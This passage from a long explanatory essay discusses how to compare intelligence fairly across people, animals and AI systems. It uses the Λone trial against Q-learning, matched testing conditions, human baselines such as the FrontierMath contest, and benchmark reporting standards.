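So Λone's measure of difficulty had some support within each group. The problem appeared when the researchers compared the groups.

### What the researchers concluded

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues thought the test was not general enough, though they said they couldn't be certain. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they thought the scores did not represent the real difference between it and people. In his thesis, Insa-Cabrera added that the test measures "something" related to intelligence, but that nobody could be sure it was intelligence itself.

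Hernández-Orallo and Dowe described the result more cheerfully to general readers in *Mammals, machines and mind games. Who's the smartest?* (The Conversation, 2011). They wrote that algorithms had outscored humans on some instances of the test, and that this "just shows that the tests are falsifiable". But a test is falsifiable if some result would count against it, and the researchers had obtained such a result.

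The researchers had reasons from outside the test to assume that people are more intelligent than Q-learning. People learn languages, plan years ahead and invent algorithms like Q-learning, and Q-learning does none of these things. Twenty minutes with an untried test is little evidence against this, so their reasoning was not circular when they blamed the test for results that contradicted their assumption.

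### Why a failed prediction doesn't identify the fault

The prediction that people would win depended on several assumptions. The test had to measure intelligence, the people had to understand the task well enough to show their ability, and Q-learning had to have no unfair advantage. If these assumptions together imply that people will win, and people don't win, at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone doesn't tell us which.

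An example with invented numbers shows how much a failed prediction should make us doubt each assumption. Suppose that the four assumptions in the table are independent, and that people are sure to win if all four are true and sure not to win otherwise. The chance that all four are true is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 43%, so the prediction that people will win has a 57% chance of failing. If it fails, the chance that a given assumption is false is its earlier chance of being false divided by 0.57.

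| Assumption | Chance that it is false, before the trial | Chance that it is false, after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The test measures intelligence | 40% | 70% |
| People understood the task well enough | 20% | 35% |
| Q-learning had no unfair advantage | 10% | 17% |
| People are more intelligent than Q-learning | 1% | 2% |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because several assumptions can be false together. The failure raises each assumption's chance of being false by the same factor, about 1.75, so it doesn't change which one we suspect most. Someone who began by thinking the screen was confusing will still mostly blame the screen.

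Even before the fault is found, Λone scores from this trial should not be used to judge whether a person or a program is more intelligent. The people may have been confused, in which case their scores understate their ability, or the test may measure a narrow skill, in which case the scores reflect only that skill. Finding the cause matters mainly for repairing the test.

### Possible causes

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wondered whether their sample was too small, with too few complex environments and too few steps in each. The interval above suggests that twenty people were enough to detect a large advantage on this version of the test. The researchers suspected that longer exercises would only increase Q-learning's lead, because it learns slowly. People also found some of the more complex patterns very difficult.

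Q-learning got some help from tuning, since it kept the settings the researchers had picked for the earlier trial. But they had picked those settings in episodes of 10,000 steps, and no exercise in Λone lasts more than 80. The best settings for long episodes may not be the best for such short exercises, so the advantage may have been modest. Rerunning Q-learning with ordinary settings would be an easy way to check how much the tuning helped.

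Confusion is a more serious possibility. After the test, the people filled in a questionnaire, which Insa Cabrera summarises in his thesis. Most had found the test motivating, so boredom is an unlikely explanation. But most also said that they hadn't understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through, and had mostly acted at random until then. They also found the colours of the cells distracting, because they tried to work out whether the colours had anything to do with the rewards.

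The gap between people and Q-learning did not change significantly with the number of cells (analysis of variance, p = 0.656). If early confusion were the whole explanation, people should have gained on Q-learning in the later exercises, once they understood the rules. The result is only moderate evidence against that explanation, because a trial of this size could miss a small change and the later exercises also required people to apply the rules to longer patterns. A better check would be to explain the rules beforehand, let people practise, and see how much their scores rise.

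The exercises also gave people little chance to build on what they had learned, as Insa-Cabrera and colleagues pointed out in their 2012 account of the project. People could carry over the general idea that one character brings rewards and another brings penalties. But each exercise had new connections, a new sequence and its own symbols for Good and Evil, so they had to learn everything specific again. People are probably much better than Q-learning at applying old knowledge to a new problem, and Λone hardly tested this.

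Legg and Veness suspected that the environments had "a simple random pattern structure", which suits algorithms better than people. A sequence like 201210200 has no underlying rule for a person to discover, and the people who took the test said such patterns were hard to memorise. Q-learning doesn't have to memorise the sequence, because its table only records which action was rewarded in each arrangement of the characters.

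There were also few possible arrangements, at most 9 × 9 × 8 = 648, because the subject and Good could each be in any of the nine cells and Evil in any of the other eight. Good and Evil repeated the same sequence whatever the subject did, so many of the same arrangements kept coming back. The 2012 account lists these features and the absence of noise among the reasons for the result, which it calls unsurprising. These explanations came after the scores were in, so they still need testing.

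We are most convinced by the explanation that the test used random patterns in small, unreactive worlds. This fits what the people said about memorising the sequences, and it explains how a simple table of rewards could score about as well as university staff. Confusion probably lowered the human scores too, but we can't tell from the trial how much each factor contributed.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggested that a deeper cause was the universal distribution, which makes simple environments more likely than complex ones. They argued that it makes rich interaction practically impossible. This would also be a problem for Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which uses the same kind of weighting. But Λone followed that definition only loosely, because its environments were all small graphs containing Good and Evil rather than a sample of all the environments a computer could run.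 Legg and Veness said that Λone "deviates significantly" from the measure they were trying to approximate, so people's failure to beat Q-learning on it isn't direct evidence against the definition.

But their own test, AIQ, might have a similar problem, since it also relies on randomly generated programs. Only artificial agents took it, so the results don't show whether people would beat Q-learning on it.

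### Adding other agents

The ANYNT researchers decided that a better test should give more weight to social behaviour, to knowledge that builds up over time, and to environments that react to the subject. They also wanted the difficulty to adapt to each subject, as the original 2010 proposal required. Insa Cabrera gives the example of testing donkeys and people on mazes that gain one wall at a time. The mazes soon become hard enough for the donkeys, but the people have to work through many trivial ones before they reach one hard enough to measure their ability.

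Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, concentrated on social behaviour. They pointed out that a very simple program can beat the smartest human at many simple tasks, so a test of mostly simple tasks will overrate simple programs. A randomly generated environment is also very unlikely to contain other intelligent agents. They compared using such environments to designing an intelligence test for Mars. They wanted the test to reflect that human intelligence evolved among other animals and people.

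Their proposal, the Darwin-Wallace distribution, starts with several randomly generated agents in a randomly generated environment. The agents act and collect rewards. After every step, each agent has a small chance of dying, and a new agent replaces it if it does. One formula they suggest for this chance is

$$d(R) = \delta\,\frac{1-R}{2} + \varepsilon$$

R is the agent's average reward so far, and δ and ε are small numbers that the designer chooses. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0, an agent that averages 0.5 has a 2.5% chance of dying at each step, and one that averages −0.5 has a 7.5% chance. Successful agents therefore tend to survive longer. Occasionally a new environment replaces the old one, so agents that are good at only one environment lose their advantage. Subjects who join later face more capable agents.

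Running this process in full would take far too much computation, so the researchers suggested that agents that do well in one round of testing become part of the environment for the next. This also helps with a circularity, because the difficulty of a social test depends on how intelligent the other agents are, which is what the test is supposed to measure. The tester can start with simple agents and work upwards.

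Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, tested the simplest part of this idea. They put six agents into the same nine-cell environments: a random agent, the follower, the oracle, Q-learning and two related learning algorithms, SARSA and QV-learning. Agents on the same cell shared its reward. The three learning algorithms had come close to the follower's score of just over 0.5 after 10,000 steps when tested alone, but they did no better than the random agent when all six competed.

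The oracle and the follower might have been taking all the rewards, so the researchers removed them. The learning algorithms still averaged less than 0.02 after 10,000 steps. The researchers then removed the random agent too and let the three learners continue for 100,000 steps. Q-learning and SARSA reached nearly 0.2, and QV-learning reached about 0.1.

The learners did badly mainly because their tables were so large. Each additional agent can be in any of nine cells, so it multiplies the number of possible arrangements by up to nine. With five additional agents, the 648 arrangements become as many as 38 million, and Q-learning treats each one as a separate situation. The learners did just as badly when all six agents shared their rewards equally to make them cooperate, and sharing also made it harder for an agent to learn whether its own action had helped.

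The 2012 study guessed that people would still manage in these environments, and said it would be "extremely informative" to repeat the human trial in them. If the guess is right, people would beat Q-learning, as the researchers had originally expected.

But that victory would need careful interpretation. Even a random agent disrupted the learning algorithms, and dealing with one takes no social intelligence. People might win just because they can ignore an irrelevant character, while Q-learning has to start a new entry in its table whenever that character moves. A program that also ignored irrelevant characters might do well without being much more intelligent. The researchers would therefore need to include algorithms that don't share Q-learning's weakness, and to fix the new version before testing people on it.

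The 2012 experiments did not deal with accumulated knowledge, which Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had already noticed would be difficult to add. A test can measure how well a subject acquires knowledge if later exercises reward what the subject learned in earlier ones. But if they reward knowledge the subject had before the test, it starts to resemble a quiz show such as *Jeopardy!*, and a program could do well by storing a lot of facts.

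### Whether anyone repeated the trial

The list of papers on anYnt's web page runs to 2013. It includes only one trial that compared people with a machine, the one with twenty university staff and students, and no trials with animals. The page is no longer properly maintained, so it could be missing later work. In 2013, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo still relied on the 2011 trial when they discussed how people had performed.

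The project aimed to include apes from the start, but animals could not yet take the twenty-minute test. According to *Keeping tabs on Skynet*, Tech Wire Asia's news report on the 2011 trial, the researchers would first have to do considerable work on the interface.

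## Giving different kinds of subject the same test

Most of the people who took Λone didn't understand its exercises until about halfway through, so their scores partly reflect how well the researchers had explained the test. Q-learning needed no explanation, because it is programmed to seek reward. Unequal conditions like these can create or hide a difference between two scores for reasons unrelated to the subjects' intelligence.

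Using the same task doesn't make the conditions equal. *Thinking Animals*, a 2012 review of a book on animal cognition, warns that presenting several species with one task is not "giving the same test". Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines a dog taking a written intelligence test that works well for people. The dog scores zero, at least partly because it can't read, so the score is almost useless as a measure of its intelligence.

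### Performance and competence

Performance is what a subject does on a test, and competence is the ability it has, which it may fail to show. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. People who know English well still misspeak, and they get lost in nested sentences such as "the cheese that the mouse that the cat chased ate was old" because they run out of working memory.

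Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers comparing people with machines should borrow the distinction between performance and competence from the study of infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to care that they will fall. They may not know that unsupported objects fall, or they may have poor control of their hands. Psychologists separated the two explanations with a puppet show, which babies only have to watch. Babies stared longer at objects that floated in the air than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they did expect unsupported objects to fall.

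A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. This is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language, although it comes from a single animal.

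Hu and Frank applied the same reasoning to machines in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). They use "task demand" to mean a feature that makes a test harder without involving the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into stories adds a task demand because it also requires reading, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

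Hu and Frank gave 13 language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, four kinds of task, each in a more demanding and a less demanding version. One task used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the more demanding version, a prompt asked the model which sentence was more grammatical, and the model had to answer 1 or 2. In the less demanding version, Hu and Frank checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability, without asking it a question. For puzzles about patterns of digits, the model had to write out the answer in the more demanding version, while in the less demanding one they compared the probabilities it gave to a fixed set of options.

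Models generally did better on the less demanding versions, and smaller models generally gained more from them. This link between size and gain was statistically significant for digit patterns (p = 0.009), grammar (p = 0.046) and predicting the last word of a passage (p = 0.005). It was not significant for trick questions, such as one asking the price of a coat when a chair and the coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. (The answer is $1.50, not $3.) Hu and Frank also tested one model on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding versions.

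Suppose a small model gets 60% of the grammar items right when prompted and 85% when researchers read off its probabilities, while a large model gets 90% and 93%. The gap between the models is 30 points with prompting but only 8 with probabilities. Most of the 30-point gap would come from the small model's trouble answering the prompt.

The less demanding version is not necessarily the right one. If a test is meant to measure whether a model can solve problems, writing out the solution is arguably part of the ability, and a model can pick the right answer from a list by luck. Researchers also can't read sentence probabilities directly from a person, so comparing a model's probabilities with people's answers to a written question removes a demand from the model but not from the people.

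### One task, several interfaces

Showing all subjects exactly the same thing can still favour one kind of subject. Firestone describes a study in which people could recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but failed abruptly when the patch shrank slightly. Image-recognition networks declined gradually on the same patches, so the researchers concluded that people and networks recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. However, they had selected the patches by testing people. When another group selected patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped abruptly.

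Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recommend adapting the interface to each kind of subject. The adapted interface must neither add information about the task nor hide any. Λone, for example, can appear as a string of characters or as a picture of coloured cells. Both contain the same information, but people would typically score much better with the picture.

Λone's neutral symbols follow this rule, because a skull for Evil would have shown people at once what Q-learning had to learn. The designers also wanted people to see easily whether they had won or lost, because Q-learning receives each reward as a plain number. People still look for meaning in neutral symbols, as they did in the colours of the cells, though one sentence in the instructions could have prevented this.

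An interface can also give away information by accident. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst found in 1907 that Hans failed if the questioner didn't know the answer, or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression changed. Testers can use Pfungst's method on any suspected cue by removing it and seeing whether the score collapses.

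One way to make the rule about information exact is to require a one-to-one mapping between the versions, so that the tester could reconstruct either from the other. This isn't enough by itself, because an encrypted picture of the board would satisfy it, but people would have to break the code before they could play. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore add that the mapping needs limits on how much computation it takes.

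Many interfaces will still qualify, so they propose scoring each subject under the one that suits it best. In simplified notation:

$$U = \max_{\theta} S(\theta)$$

Here θ is one setting of the interface's timing and resolution, S(θ) is the score the subject would reach under that setting with unlimited testing time, and U is the highest of these scores. If a person would eventually average 0.10 with character strings, 0.24 with coloured cells and 0.30 with coloured cells and a slower display, U is 0.30.

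A real tester can try only some of the settings and may miss the best one, so the result will tend to be too low. It can also be too high, because a long search gives the subject practice. The tester can restart a program for each setting but may need new people each time, because people can't start afresh.

Luck is another source of error. If 20 settings are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 0.03, the best of the 20 scores will be about 0.056 too high on average. The tester should therefore measure the winning setting again on new items. The search should also be about equally thorough for every kind of subject. In the Λone comparison, Q-learning was run with the best of 400 combinations of settings, while all twenty people used the same interface.

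### Senses, controls and instructions

*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (2020) lists three preconditions for comparing species. Every animal must be able to perceive the apparatus and tell the stimuli apart, handle the apparatus easily, and want to take part. Trouble perceiving the stimuli or handling the apparatus lowers scores even on items that require no thought, so testers can check for it by starting with such items. If an animal doesn't fetch food in plain view, its failure in a maze is weak evidence that it can't plan.

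People can also struggle with a task because of how it is set up. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), which concerns a virtual world with tasks adapted from animal research, points out that reaction times, controls and the look of the objects might make a task harder on a screen than in a laboratory. If the controls are the problem, people should do much better after a few minutes of just moving around the virtual world.

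A machine can seem less like a person than it is because its senses are sharper. An image classifier reads every detail in the file, while a person sees the picture through a screen and an eye. Classifiers sometimes change their answer after an alteration too small for people to see, and some researchers took this as proof that machines process images in an utterly different way. Firestone describes an experiment in which the altered images had to fool classifiers that received them through a model of the human retina. The alterations that made these classifiers label a cat as a dog added visibly doglike features. People who saw the images briefly also tended to answer "dog", so some of the original difference between people and machines came from the eye.

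Subjects also need to have the same answers available. One classifier, which could only choose from a fixed list of labels, called a meaningless pattern a "crossword puzzle", where a person might have said "grey bars on a swirling background". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, those people agreed with the machines more often than expected by chance.

Misunderstood instructions can lower a score as much as a lack of ability can. In an n-back task, the subject sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter n places earlier. GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, did worse as n rose from 1 to 3, and one group of researchers attributed this to a limited working memory like that of people. Hu and Lewis, in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, raise the possibility that a low-scoring model has misunderstood the task.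 The errors can help distinguish these explanations. A subject that has misunderstood may consistently compare each letter with the one two places back instead of three, while a subject with a poor memory should make more scattered mistakes. Rewording the instructions or adding a worked example should also help the first subject much more than the second.

### Motivation, practice and prior knowledge

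Identical rewards can be unfair, because subjects want different things. As Firestone notes, researchers use water for rodents, stickers for children and money for adults. Low motivation usually lowers scores, and its signs include skipped items, careless quick answers and a decline towards the end of a session. Nobody can show that a sticker matters as much to a child as water does to a thirsty rat, but a tester can offer a larger reward and see whether the score rises. If it doesn't, low motivation is probably not limiting the subject's score.

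Differences in practice can look like differences in intelligence. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) traces several apparent differences between species to details of the procedure, such as how many different stimuli the animals saw in training. Andrew Lampinen found the same kind of problem in a comparison of how people and language models handle nested grammar, because the two had been prepared differently. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, cite his study to show that people and models need to be tested under carefully matched conditions.

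Unequal practice shows up in the learning curve. Suppose one subject climbs from 40% to 80% during a session, while a better-prepared subject stays at 70% throughout. Which subject scores higher depends on when the tester stops, and a single average doesn't show the first subject's improvement. The tester should report the whole curve, or let every subject practise until its scores level off.

Subjects' prior learning is much harder to match. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained on over 160,000 recorded games and then played more than 100 million against itself. Lee can't have played more than 50,000 games in his life. Critics often cite such figures as evidence that neural networks learn far less efficiently than people.

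Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, replies that critics undercount human experience. When a baby spends ten minutes with a new toy, an adult watching may count one example. But human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images per second, so the baby gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy, and the brain replays memories many times during sleep. Buckner therefore thinks tens of thousands of examples might be a fairer count. This seems too high if it treats each view as a separate lesson, since successive views are nearly identical. His argument is stronger for "one-shot" learning, as when an adult sees a new handwritten character once and can then recognise and draw it, because that adult has spent years reading and writing other characters.

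Buckner calls the underlying bias "anthropofabulation", which means judging other subjects against an exaggerated picture of human ability. His examples from animal research include experiments that tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. The simplest remedy is to test people on tasks that everyone assumes they find easy. Bending a wire into a hook, for example, turned out to be surprisingly hard when researchers checked.

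Prior knowledge raises a score most on familiar material, so a tester can check for its effect by changing how a problem looks while keeping its logic. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They shuffled the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, and showed the solver the new order. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models in the study did substantially worse.

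### Time, attempts and tools

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo distinguish the time a subject has to respond from the time the information stays visible. Display time can matter a great deal. A chimpanzee called Ayumu could note the positions of the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to locate even one of them that quickly. A test with such short displays would rank Ayumu above those people even if the test was meant to measure reasoning. Subjects with too little time to respond also leave items unanswered, and scores rise when the tester relaxes the limit. To deal with this, the test they proposed in 2010 starts fast and slows down if the subject does badly. The tester should keep the limit if speed is part of what the test is meant to measure.

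Extra attempts raise scores quickly. If a subject solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A system with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Image-recognition benchmarks often count an answer as correct if the right label is among the machine's top few choices, while people usually give only one. Reporting the score after each attempt shows how much of an advantage comes from the extra chances.

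Tools such as calculators, search engines and notepads raise scores by replacing part of an ability. A notepad, for example, might have helped people with the Λone patterns they found hard to memorise. Whether allowing one would have been fairer depends on whether the test is meant to measure memory. Running the test with and without the tool shows how much the tool raises scores, and the gain should be largest on items with a lot to remember or calculate.

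### A difference that remained

Firestone's best example of a difference that remained after these checks comes from simple drawings of two shapes. Kim and colleagues (2018) trained nine image-recognition networks on them. The networks easily learned to tell whether the shapes were touching, but performed at or barely above chance at telling whether they were the same. On one problem of this kind, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

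The people did better than the networks, so blurry vision can't explain this result. Both chose between the same two answers, and nobody had tailored the drawings to people. Firestone concludes that the difference between people and these networks is probably deep.

Buckner's point about prior experience suggests an objection missing from this list of checks. The people had spent a lifetime comparing objects before they saw their six examples. But Firestone mentions that ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks, and a duckling has had much less practice than an adult human, so experience is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

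Kim and colleagues also concluded that networks without feedback connections are fundamentally unable to learn such relations efficiently. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argue from their visual reasoning experiments in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that feedback might not be necessary. Kim and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence about how many examples the networks they tested needed than about what every network of that type can learn.

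### Preparing a comparison

*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) recommends that AI researchers adopt the methods of comparative cognition, the study of animal behaviour, because that field has dealt with similar problems for decades. Rane and colleagues make a similar case, using the example of transitive inference (if A outranks B and B outranks C, then A outranks C). According to Ying and colleagues, both groups emphasise careful behavioural tests that don't assume other subjects are like people.

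No single experiment can match everything. Firestone asks only that researchers either run a further test to deal with a mismatch or explain why it doesn't matter. Someone preparing a comparison could work through this list:

1. Decide whether speed, memory, reading and the use of tools are part of the construct.
2. Write down everything each kind of subject could learn about the task from its interface and instructions.
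3. Start with items that anyone who can see, respond and follow the instructions should pass, and decide in advance what to do about subjects who fail them.
4. Record each subject's practice and, as far as possible, its earlier experience with similar problems.
5. Fix the time, attempts, tools and rewards, and give a reason for every difference between kinds of subject.
6. Put similar effort into finding good settings for each kind of subject, then retest the best ones on new items.
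7. Choose the mismatch most likely to explain the expected result, run the test again without it, and publish both sets of scores.

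## Measuring human performance for comparison

Even when people and machines take a test under well-matched conditions, the tester has to decide which people to include and how to turn their results into a score. The resulting human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same test under stated conditions.

How to measure human performance depends on what the baseline is for. Most often, it helps readers interpret a model's reported score. A score of 60% on a set of chemistry problems means little to most readers until they learn that chemistry graduates average 45%. Testers also use people's results to set the difficulty of items, for instance by putting the problems that most people solve at the start of the test. Finally, a baseline can be evidence for or against the test's validity, as it was when university staff and students failed to beat Q-learning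 on Λone.

### Which people and which score

Suppose a machine answers six of the ten questions on a reasoning test correctly. Five adults from the general public score 80%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 20%, and between them they solve nine of the ten questions. Three ten-year-olds average 30%, and two professional logicians average 85%. These numbers are invented, but a tester who had them could publish any of the following comparisons:

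| Human score | Value | The machine's 60% is |
|---|---|---|
| Average ten-year-old | 30% | Above human |
| Average adult | 50% | Above human |
| Best adult | 80% | Below human |
| Average logician | 85% | Below human |
| Questions that at least one adult solved | 90% | Below human |

The tester would give readers more information by also reporting the spread and saying that the machine did at least as well as four of the five adults. The best individual score and the pooled score are especially hard to interpret alone. Both tend to rise as the tester adds people, so a tester who wanted the machine to lose could keep recruiting adults until someone beat it.

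Experts are the natural comparison for a claim about professional work, but a poor one for a claim about general intelligence, since a logician's advantage may come from years of practice with similar problems. Ordinary adults are a better comparison for general intelligence, and children can help too. Older children reason better than younger ones on average, so if ten-year-olds matched adults on a reasoning test, the tester would need to explain why the scores didn't rise with age.

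Five adults are too few to establish even the average. Their scores have a standard deviation of 22.4 points, and the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{22.4}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 10 \text{ points}$$

With so few people, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, from about 22% to 78%. The average adult could therefore score well above or well below the machine. With 125 adults and the same spread, the standard error would be 2 points and the interval about 46% to 54%, so the machine's lead on these questions would be clear.

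McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting how AI models do on tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Drawing on a 2025 paper about human baselines by Wei and colleagues, they recommend calculating the necessary sample size in advance. They also warn that testers sometimes give people a shorter test to save money, which makes human and AI scores harder to compare.

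Recruitment can raise or lower the human average. People who volunteer for a reasoning test probably enjoy reasoning, while people who do online studies for money may hurry through it. Bonuses for correct answers reduce hurrying, and so does excluding careless participants, but exclusion gives the tester another way to choose the result. Excluding the adult who scored 20% raises the average to 57.5%, and also excluding the one who scored 40% raises it to 63%, above the machine's score. The tester should set the exclusion rule beforehand and base it on something other than the score, such as easy questions that check attention.

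### How much the procedure matters

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how much a human score depends on the testing procedure. They took 960 questions about images from ten AI benchmarks and had 153 people answer them, with each person taking a share. Some images stayed on the screen for only 80 milliseconds, and others stayed until the person moved on. People also saw the question either before the image or only afterwards. In the main study every question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The hundred people who took this version online scored as follows:

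| Time with the image | Question first appears | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | Before the image | 81.0% |

Thirteen of the 20 models in the study beat people in the hardest of these conditions, but only six beat them in the easiest. Kang and colleagues recommend the easiest condition as the standard reference because it is closest to how models receive the questions and people agreed most in it.

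They caution that even this score isn't the best people can do. V*, one of the ten benchmarks, asks about small details in large images. Its creators reported human accuracy of 98.95%, but people scored 60.6% under the recommended procedure. The two figures come from different sets of questions, and the published one is for the original answer options. But people generally did worse with more options, so the change of format is unlikely to explain the gap. The participants couldn't zoom in, which probably explains much more of it.

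### The FrontierMath contest

FrontierMath is a benchmark of about 300 mathematics problems, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to problems that Fields Medal winners find difficult. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest that the research organisation held in 2025 to answer that question.

Epoch AI recruited mathematicians through a public call, *FrontierMath competition*, which required exceptional ability, shown, for example, by a PhD or a very strong record in student competitions. About forty people, mostly from around Boston, took part in eight teams of four or five. Most teams had roughly equal numbers of undergraduates and subject experts. Each team had four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. The participants could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. The top three teams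 won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150.

Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning rather than knowledge, because AI models already knew more mathematics than any one person. It therefore chose seven general questions that a strong undergraduate could follow and sixteen advanced ones that suited the experts who had signed up. This helped the human teams, but it was sensible given the purpose.

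The opponent was OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the best AI system on FrontierMath. The human question counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Questions solved, out of 23 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | About 4.4 | 19% |
| Typical range of teams | 3 to 6 | 13% to 26% |
| At least one team | 8 | 35% |
| o4-mini-medium | 5 | 22% |

The model beat the average team by less than one question, so they effectively tied. It lost to the pooled score by three questions, but the pooled score gave people up to eight attempts at each question, and the model had only one. The average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had experts in all four advanced subjects. Epoch AI judged that the fairest human figure for these questions was between 20% and 30%.

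The time limit may also have held people back. The model took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite one. The prizes may also have affected the results. Teams earned two points for an advanced question, one for a general question, and a bonus point for each subject in which they solved at least one question. A team trying to win would therefore not always try to solve as many questions as possible, but the published percentages are based on the number solved.

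To estimate a human score for the whole benchmark, Epoch AI reweighted the contest results, because research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of FrontierMath. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. Epoch AI concluded that the most informative human baseline was between 30% and 50%.

But the same reweighting gave o4-mini-medium about 37%, although it had scored 19% on the full benchmark. If the method inflated the human scores by the same factor, they should be about 15% and 27%. Epoch AI suspected that the contest's easier questions were unusually easy for their level. The labels "undergraduate", "graduate" and "research" were too imprecise to estimate a score on one set of problems from a score on another, which is why measured difficulty is useful.

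Models have since moved well past these figures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts their 2025 score at 40.7%, which is in the middle of the suggested human range. Pooling results raised the models' score, as it did for people, and by October 2025 models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached 94% by September 2026.

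However, the contest and the latest scores are based on slightly different versions of the test. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 problems corrected and five removed in those tiers. Some contest teams may therefore have lost marks for correct answers. Corrections might raise the human scores somewhat, but models are almost certainly ahead of teams working under the contest's conditions, because 94% is far above even the pooled estimate of 52%.

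### What developers report

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* recorded one for 146 benchmark entries and none for 305, so only about a third had one. Kang and colleagues audited 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images and found a higher share with baselines, but 52 still had none. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. The original studies may have measured human performance carefully, but readers can't check this without such details.

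Leaving out the human score can change how a result looks. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether its abilities were worrying. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

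One of these comparisons was unfair to the experts. On a virology troubleshooting test, the experts had to identify every correct answer, while the model had to pick only one. Reed and colleagues point out this mismatch, and another of their examples suggests that it affects scores. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the single-answer version, but 35% and 44% on the harder version.

The STREAM standard from McCaslin and colleagues would make such problems easier to spot. It sets a minimum for each part of a baseline and asks for more detail for full credit:

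| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Number and qualifications | How the tester recruited them |
| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the average | A measure of uncertainty and a reason for the choice of summary |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the tester motivated people and how long a typical question took |
| If there is no baseline | A reason, and another way to interpret the model's score | Support for the reason, and the main uncertainties of the alternative |

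Testers should also disclose likely recruitment bias and any important difference between the human and machine versions of the test. Epoch AI's account of its contest is unusually good by these rules. It covers recruitment, the local bias, time, tools and prizes, though it gives a range of team scores rather than a confidence interval and reports time spent only for favourite problems.

A tester can reasonably go without a human baseline if there are legal obstacles, the cost is prohibitive, or readers would learn nothing new from human results. The tester might then ask a panel of experts which scores should cause concern, or compare the model with a more capable one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with other models can have a ratcheting effect, in which each new model looks unremarkable beside the last even after their abilities have become dangerous.

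Following these reporting rules doesn't make the underlying study good. A tester could follow them all and still be describing three bored students who spent ten minutes on the test. McCaslin and colleagues note that in safety testing, if people don't perform at their best, the baseline is too low and the model looks more dangerous than it is.

### Why one average is weak evidence about validity

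A well-measured average can be a perfectly good yardstick. It is much less useful for deciding whether a test measures intelligence, because very different patterns of answers can produce the same average. Suppose a second machine takes the ten-question reasoning test and also scores 60%:

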